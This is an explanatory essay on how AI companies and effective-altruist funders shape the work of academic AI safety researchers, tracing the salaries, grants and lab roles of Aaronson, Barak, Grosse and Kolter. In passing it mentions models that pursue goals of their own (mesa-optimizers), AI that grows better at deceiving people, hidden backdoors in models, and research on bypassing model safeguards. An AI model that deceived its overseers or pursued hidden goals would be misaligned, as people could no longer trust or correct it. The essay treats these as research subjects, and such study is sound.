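Company ties may have more effect on which questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with six universities, including Carnegie Mellon. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to products already in use. The study found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive product features.

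Barak's and Grosse's research fits this pattern, since both mostly study how training shapes a model. But their employers didn't necessarily choose these topics. Grosse was working on the mathematics behind EK-FAC in 2015, years before Anthropic existed, and many safety researchers outside companies also think alignment is the most important problem. Dual appointments also complicate the comparison, because a paper by Barak comes from both a company and a university. The worry applies more to the field as a whole. If labs hire many of the best researchers and most of those hires study alignment, fewer will be left to study other questions, such as whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier.

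Research on social media shows how this might look after another decade. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the papers on the subject in top journals had authors with ties to the industry, most of them undisclosed. Those papers tended to focus on topics other than the effects of the platforms' own design. The study is observational, so it can't show whether the ties changed the researchers' interests or companies preferred researchers whose interests already suited them. The four professors' ties are better disclosed. Their lab roles are well known, and Barak lists his in his profile.

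In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Of the computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding they could trace, just over half had received money directly from large technology companies. The share rose above 80% when they also counted past jobs and support during graduate school. Many of Grosse's colleagues in his department therefore probably have some industry tie too, which makes it hard to contrast him with them. But the figures measure how common the ties are, not how they affect research. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on a danger, whereas several AI companies advertise the dangers of their own technology.

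In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Science, 2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compiled data on hiring, publications, computing and benchmarks that bear on how much AI research depends on industry. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry produced 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, and its models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. These figures cover AI in general and predate ChatGPT, but they help to explain why a professor who wanted to study the largest models would go to an industry lab.

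### Students and teaching

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied more than 200 AI professors who left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. After the professors left, students at those universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the departing professors had tenure, worked on deep learning or came from top universities. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely reason was that students had learned less about AI.

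Startups are an odd measure for AI safety, because a university might also hope to produce critics and civil servants in that field. The mechanism should still apply, since students can't learn from an absent professor. It applies most to long full-time absences such as Madry's. Barak's part-time post at Harvard was designed to avoid the problem, and his industry job may have improved his teaching. His AI safety course gives Harvard students regular contact with someone who trains frontier models. The summer before the course first ran, Barak publicly asked for suggestions about what to include, which was sensible because he knows one company's methods best.

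Doctoral students may benefit even more. Juhan Bae and Cem Anil of Toronto could test their mathematics on a 52-billion-parameter model because Grosse's 2023 project ran at Anthropic. Few other students had a supervisor who could arrange that. But the company could have refused, and a thesis that relies on its data can't go ahead without its permission to publish. A careful student would get that permission in writing before starting three years of work.

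Students with no connection to an AI company also face pressure, though it is less visible. If most of them will look for jobs in industry, a harsh paper about OpenAI or Anthropic criticizes a likely employer. An ambitious student has more to lose by writing one than Barak or Grosse, who have tenure.

A university affiliation also doesn't guarantee the freedom to test a lab's products. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service could deter independent researchers from looking for dangerous behaviour, because companies could suspend their accounts or threaten them with legal action. They asked labs to promise not to punish good-faith safety research. Academics who work on open-weight models don't face this problem, but those who test closed models still depend on accounts controlled by the company they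 are scrutinising.

Former insiders such as Aaronson and Duvenaud are unusually well placed to criticize AI companies publicly, because they know how a lab works and have secure university jobs. Their knowledge will go out of date, though. Aaronson left OpenAI before it released its first reasoning model.

### The argument about capture

When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, a researcher who had also once been affiliated with the company replied that AI companies had captured AI safety. He wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. He thought the field most needed people who would honestly discuss what the companies were doing, and he took the appointment as a commitment not to do so. He resigned his membership of Constellation, a research centre where Christiano's views were influential.

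Christiano's statement is evidence against part of this. He warned about the whole industry, including OpenAI, and one reader found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. But he did not assess OpenAI's particular safety practices, and his readers understood that he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

Joint statements face the same pressure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of the labs, went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and accused it of softpedaling, for instance by opening with the "dramatically better future" that AI could create when experts disagreed about how likely it was to destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz shared some of his objections but thought the vague wording was deliberate and correct, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. Soares and Mowshowitz can both be right.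 If a safety movement needs the labs' employees to sign, and the labs' endorsement to make signing comfortable, it will say only what both groups can accept, even if every signer is honest.

Another objection came from a reader who thought any technical job at OpenAI was unethical because the company would use the results to make more capable products, but that a seat on the safety committee was defensible. OpenAI has used safety research this way before. Axios noted that Christiano, while at OpenAI, helped lay the foundations for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He developed it as alignment research, and the company later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough that millions of people wanted it. By this reasoning, Kolter has chosen well, while Barak and Grosse may be speeding up the thing they worry about. But the same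 technique taught models to refuse dangerous requests. A lab without safety researchers would probably still build powerful models, and they would be worse behaved.

The argument for working inside a company is that insiders can do things outsiders can't. An outside academic could not have delayed an OpenAI release, as Kolter's committee did, or tried confessions on GPT-5. In exchange, the public loses some frank commentary. One reply to the charge of capture was that this trade is fair, and that some thoughtful people should give up part of their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions while others stay fully independent.

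That division of labour needs enough well-informed people on the independent side. A reader in the same discussion said he often wondered what Christiano would think of new developments, and asked who else he could now turn to. Someone used an AI search engine to list candidates and concluded that none really fit.

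## Whether company jobs replaced effective altruist support

Outsiders can often find out who paid for a professor's research, because funders announce their grants. Coefficient Giving has announced funding for three of the four professors: Aaronson, Grosse and Kolter. Aaronson's grant came in 2025, the year after he left OpenAI.

That timing is a problem for a tempting argument about the company posts:

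1. Before 2022, professors needed money from effective altruists to work on alignment.
2. A post at a lab gives them the same kind of support.
3. The labs' own money comes from customers and commercial investors.
4. A professor with a lab post is therefore independent of effective altruism.

Barak's career comes closest to fitting this, and Aaronson's runs almost exactly the other way.

### Aaronson took the grant after the job

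In January 2022, before Aaronson worked for OpenAI, the EA-linked donor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave him $200,000 to direct to charities of his choice. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) asked his readers for suggestions. He said he didn't plan to focus on AI-risk groups, because the fund's other advisers already covered them, or on quantum computing, which he said "a zillion government agencies, companies, and venture capitalists" already funded. None of the money was for Aaronson's own work, so he didn't come to depend on it.

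OpenAI approached him that spring. He told Filan that he was sceptical and had asked the company why it wanted a quantum computing theorist. For years the older alignment research had reminded him of theology, because researchers reasoned about an all-powerful being without a mathematical theory or experiments that could show when they were wrong. GPT-3 gave researchers something to test. An EA funder could have paid him to think about alignment in 2015, but he would have had no such model to try his ideas on.

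In 2025, Aaronson announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* a grant from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to build a group of students and postdocs in Austin. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists the grant at $1.65 million over three years. The group would work on some of the topics he had thought about at OpenAI, such as hidden backdoors in models and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. It would also take theoretical problems from anyone in the alignment community.

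So for Aaronson the company job led to EA money. It may well have helped him get the grant, since he could now propose problems he had worked on for two years. His other funding options were also getting worse. In the same post he said he had applied for several grants to continue his quantum research, but he wasn't sure the National Science Foundation would survive without being greatly diminished. Three years earlier he had thought quantum computing was too well funded to need Tallinn's help.

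If Coefficient Giving declines to renew the grant, Aaronson will keep his professorship and can go back to quantum computing, but a postdoc he hired with the money would have to find another job. Funders therefore have more power over a tenured professor's group than over the professor.

Aaronson's colleagues in alignment also come largely from EA circles. He and some of his students work closely with Christiano's Alignment Research Center. When he joined OpenAI, he joked that he was following in his own student's footsteps. He is also on the faculty list of UT Austin's AI+Human Objectives Initiative. The initiative says Open Philanthropy supports it. Good Ventures lists $885,000 for safety research and field-building led by two other members, and UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* reports another Coefficient Giving grant to the initiative in November 2025.

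Some ideas came from the company, though. When a reader doubted that theory could help, Aaronson recalled an argument that Sutskever and others had made when he joined. They said that trying something and seeing it work isn't enough in safety research, so it matters what one can prove.

Aaronson still doesn't hold what he calls the orthodox view of alignment, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls his own position "Reform" alignment. Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap to AI that can deceive everyone, while Aaronson expects models to get better at deception gradually, with clumsy attempts that researchers can study. He explained his views to the effective altruism club at his university in 2022, and Coefficient Giving funded him anyway. That suggests its grants don't require agreement with the movement's most pessimistic members.

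### Barak had little EA money to replace

A web search for a Coefficient Giving grant to Barak instead turned up one to Harvard, his university. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* describes $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal representations of their users and themselves. The funder made the award in January 2024, the month Barak reportedly joined OpenAI.

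A web search found no grant to Barak, but that is weak evidence that he never had one. The search didn't cover the funder's whole database, and a single grant notice can cover two dozen researchers, as the notice for Grosse's grant does. Money can also reach a laboratory through another nonprofit.

Barak clearly had plenty of other support. He lists Packard and Sloan fellowships and an appointment as a Simons investigator, which are prestigious awards unconnected to effective altruism. He received them for his work as a theorist, and none of the funders he now names at Harvard is an EA organisation either. When he moved into alignment, OpenAI gave him a salary, colleagues and frontier models, and he did not have to persuade an EA funder to get them.

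Barak's job is the best evidence for the argument that company jobs replaced effective altruist support, but "replaced" is inaccurate. The job let Barak skip a stage of such support that some other academics had gone through.

He hasn't avoided effective altruists themselves, and there is no reason he should. He publishes essays on LessWrong, which many of them read, and did so before OpenAI hired him. Readers who criticise him in the comments can't cut off his research funding.

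### Grosse took the grant before the job

In April 2022 Coefficient Giving made a joint award to researchers working on alignment in deep learning. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, including Grosse, and a total of $14.5 million. Another Open Philanthropy notice of the same award gives a total of $15.7 million and lists Grosse's project under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Neither notice gives Grosse's share. An equal split of the smaller total would be about $600,000 each, but the actual amounts may have varied a lot.

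Sam Bowman received a grant in the same round for work on human feedback and joined Anthropic that year. Monte MacDiarmid, another recipient, also went to Anthropic, and Grosse was there by 2023. Three people out of 24 don't prove that anyone joined Anthropic because of the grants, but they suggest that the funder and the company were looking for the same kind of researcher.

Grosse received public money long before this. CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* lists a Canadian government postdoctoral fellowship in 2015, an Ontario award for early-career researchers in 2018 and a Sloan fellowship in 2021. CIFAR also gave him an AI chair in 2017 and renewed it in 2023. He could have kept studying how neural networks train without help from effective altruists. The grant supported a turn towards safety that he had already begun.

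Grosse explained that turn in a statement for a group of academics assembled by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2015 grant round. The institute's *Roger Grosse* page describes him as an assistant professor, so he probably wrote the statement before the Anthropic job. He thought people were likely to build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades, and that a good outcome depended on preparing well in advance. He meant to focus on safety as much as he could without lowering the quality of his research. The statement doesn't mention effective altruism, but EA funders had come to alignment by much the same reasoning.

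One project Grosse listed was to work out when "mesa-optimizers" are likely to arise. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had introduced the term in 2019, in work associated with Yudkowsky's institute. Hubinger later joined Anthropic and publicly posted an internal essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), in which he thanked Grosse, Bowman and Leike among others for their comments. Grosse was therefore using ideas from this community while he was still only a professor, before he joined the same company as Hubinger.

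Help also goes the other way, as Grosse mentors newcomers through MATS, which Coefficient Giving has funded heavily. His MATS page, *Roger Grosse*, lists one or two hours of meetings a week with each fellow. MATS needs mentors like him more than he needs MATS, since experienced mentors are scarce and he already has students in Toronto.

No later grant to Grosse has turned up. Open Philanthropy listed $520,000 for machine learning research and $80,000 for alignment research at Toronto, but the grant titles don't include any professors' names. In 2024 he became a senior fellow of AI2050, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*. AI2050 is a programme of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt isn't usually counted as an effective altruist, so the fellowship makes Grosse less reliant on effective altruist money. But Schmidt did invest in the first large funding round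 of Anthropic, Grosse's employer.

### Kolter's board seat pays for no research

Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon $330,000 over three years for Kolter's research on adversarial robustness, "as a means to improve AI safety." The yearly $110,000 was enough for about one doctoral student. Government funders already took robustness research seriously, so he could probably have found the money elsewhere. Catherine Olsson, the programme officer who handled the grant, later worked at Anthropic.

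Kolter's university, Carnegie Mellon, has continued to receive such grants. Open Philanthropy gave $343,235 for his colleague Aditi Raghunathan's work on inputs designed to make models fail. In May 2025 it gave $584,108 for research by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu on making models forget what they have learned, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2026), which checked the grant against a copy of the database. Neither grant was for Kolter, and it would be a stretch to say they put him under an obligation to Open Philanthropy.

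Kolter has newer support from Schmidt. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program* says he will study why an attack designed for one model often works on others. This research matters for his committee as well as his laboratory, because an attacker could develop a method on a free model and then use it against OpenAI's.

OpenAI pays Kolter personally for his board seat, which doesn't fund his students. His position therefore tests the argument differently from the staff jobs. It gave him authority over a company without changing where his research money came from, and he could resign without closing any of his university research projects.

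Kolter does have links to EA-funded people. Andy Zou, first author on his team's 2023 paper about bypassing safeguards, also listed an affiliation with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with money from Coefficient Giving. Christiano now sits on Kolter's committee. But Kolter's idea of safety is broader than the extinction risks that first drew effective altruists to AI, and includes a chatbot's effects on mental health.

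### Where the labs got their money

A professor who exchanges a grant for a company salary still depends on the same donors if they fund the company. This was partly true of OpenAI in 2017. Coefficient Giving's $30 million grant, paid over three years, was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised in donations. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Dario Amodei and Christiano were advising the funder while working at OpenAI, where they helped start the safety group.

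Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for the same funder, Coefficient Giving, joined the board that year but lost her seat when Altman returned in 2023. In March 2026 OpenAI raised about 4,000 times as much from investors as Coefficient Giving had granted it, so no effective altruist funder could now threaten the company by withdrawing support.

EA-linked money mattered even more to Anthropic. Tallinn led a 2021 round that raised $124 million, with Moskovitz and Schmidt also investing. Bankman-Fried led a 2022 round that raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from him and his associates. By the time Grosse received his grant in April 2022, EA-linked investors had led both of Anthropic's big rounds. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

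*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's total fundraising at $141 billion, of which those two rounds make up about 0.5%. Anthropic then sold $81.3 billion of shares when it went public in November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's report that the company had $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

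Early investors can have a lasting influence on a company even after their share of its funding shrinks. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried backed Anthropic before it had a product to sell, and its founders still run it. Tsai also quotes The Register's report that the seven founders will keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints a majority of the board. Two of the trust's first five members were Christiano and Zach Robinson, who was running an EA organisation at the time. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

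### Company shares could become EA grants

Anthropic money is also about to go to charities, and some will probably reach EA causes. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they don't profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the founders' total holdings at about $99 billion. A month later, at the IPO price, the pledged 80% alone was worth $112 billion. The founders can revoke the pledge, and they haven't decided who will receive the money.

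Staff donations may arrive sooner. About half of Anthropic's employees are in a program that adds up to three company shares for every one they pledge. Canelakes reports an estimate of $23 billion in pledged shares and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. The price had fallen to $87.64 by November 23, which would reduce the total to about $70 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

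Nobody knows how much of the staff money will go to effective altruism. Employees can choose other causes, and charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are hoping for a share. But the movement has influenced the company from the start. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls a car journey on which he and Amodei, then both doctoral students, discussed which charities could do the most good. If 1% of the money went to university research on AI safety, it would pay for more than 400 grants the size of Aaronson's.

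EA money is becoming less of an alternative to lab money. By 2028 a professor could turn down a job at Anthropic, take a grant from an EA donor, and still be living on money that came from Anthropic shares. A donor who has sold the shares no longer has a stake in the company's success, but one who still holds them, or plans to give more next year, might be reluctant to fund a paper that damages the share price.

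### How well the argument holds up

Barak, Grosse and Kolter all had other funders for the research they were already doing, so the claim that professors once needed EA money is too broad. The claim is more plausible for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, which few agencies would support. Even in that field, Aaronson is the only one of the four who clearly built a group with EA money, and he did it three years after the need should have faded if the argument were right.

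The second step depends on a grant and a company post being interchangeable. If they were, we would expect professors to give up EA grants once they had company posts. Aaronson had no known research grant before his post and received $1.65 million after it. Grosse and Kolter had grants before their posts and have no known ones since, but both also gained support from Schmidt, so the posts may not explain the change. A web search found no grants to Barak. A professor may also have good reason to take both kinds of support, because a lab supplies a frontier model and the chance to change a product, while a grant pays for students who can publish without asking a company.

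The third step is accurate about the labs today. It was wrong about Anthropic in April 2022 and may become less accurate again, this time because Anthropic's shares are turning into charitable funds.

Some critics would say these four were bad test cases, because a tenured professor with a Simons or CIFAR award didn't need anyone's support. One could reply that even a tenured professor may find nobody willing to pay for students on an unpopular subject. That reply is fair for Barak, who entered a new field without having to find a new funder. It applies less to Kolter, whose subject hardly changed.

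Another objection is that a lab's safety team can in effect be an EA institution. Christiano and Amodei helped build OpenAI's, and many of Anthropic's early safety staff came from the same circles. A professor who joins such a team may adopt its view of which risks matter, no matter who pays the salary. But colleagues can influence a professor without controlling anything the professor needs. Christiano published his theory of how weak systems might check strong ones, so Aaronson could keep using it even if the two fell out. Aaronson owes Christiano a good deal but, in Emerson's sense, depends on him much less. Managers have the power to fire people or assign computing time, and at OpenAI they outlasted the directors with EA ties who challenged Altman in 2023.

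It is also risky to generalise from a few famous people. The case of Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, suggests that the four aren't unusual, since Open Philanthropy gave her Berkeley laboratory $775,000 and another $59,400 through a nonprofit, but she is famous too. Most academics will never get an offer that lets them keep a professorship and work on a frontier model, and many still apply to the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 it awarded $412,500 to a Canadian team working on AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It has since put $160 million into a single new safety organisation, Resolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

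Having more funders probably reduces those academics' dependence on effective altruism more than company jobs do. The UK government's AI Security Institute set up a fund called The Alignment Project, and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced its first grants from a total of £27 million. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the fund, so even this money isn't fully independent of the labs. Still, a researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can now apply to a government fund specifically for alignment research, which hardly anyone could do in 2015.

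Barak's career supports a weaker version of the argument, that a professor can do serious safety research without EA money. One good case is enough to show that this is possible, but not that an assistant professor with no contacts at a frontier lab could do the same.

The table sets out each professor's position on the four questions about dependence as of December 2026.

| Professor | Salary | Research money, computing and models | Ideas and colleagues | Who can end the arrangement |
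| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aaronson | UT Austin | Coefficient Giving, about $550,000 a year for alignment; no known access to a lab's internal models | Christiano's research centre; former OpenAI colleagues | Coefficient Giving can decline to renew, which would hurt his group most |
| Barak | Harvard and OpenAI | Simons, Kempner and federal money at Harvard; computing and models from OpenAI; no EA grant found | Theoretical computer science; OpenAI's alignment staff | OpenAI can end the job and his access; Harvard controls the part-time chair |
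| Grosse | Toronto and Anthropic, in unknown proportions | CIFAR and Schmidt money; computing and models from Anthropic; a share of an EA award in 2022 | Toronto students, MATS fellows and Anthropic's alignment staff | Anthropic can end the job and his access, but not the professorship |
| Kolter | Carnegie Mellon, plus a director's fee from OpenAI | Schmidt money; an earlier EA grant of $330,000 | Carnegie Mellon, Gray Swan and the other committee members | The Foundation's board can presumably replace him as chair; his laboratory would carry on |
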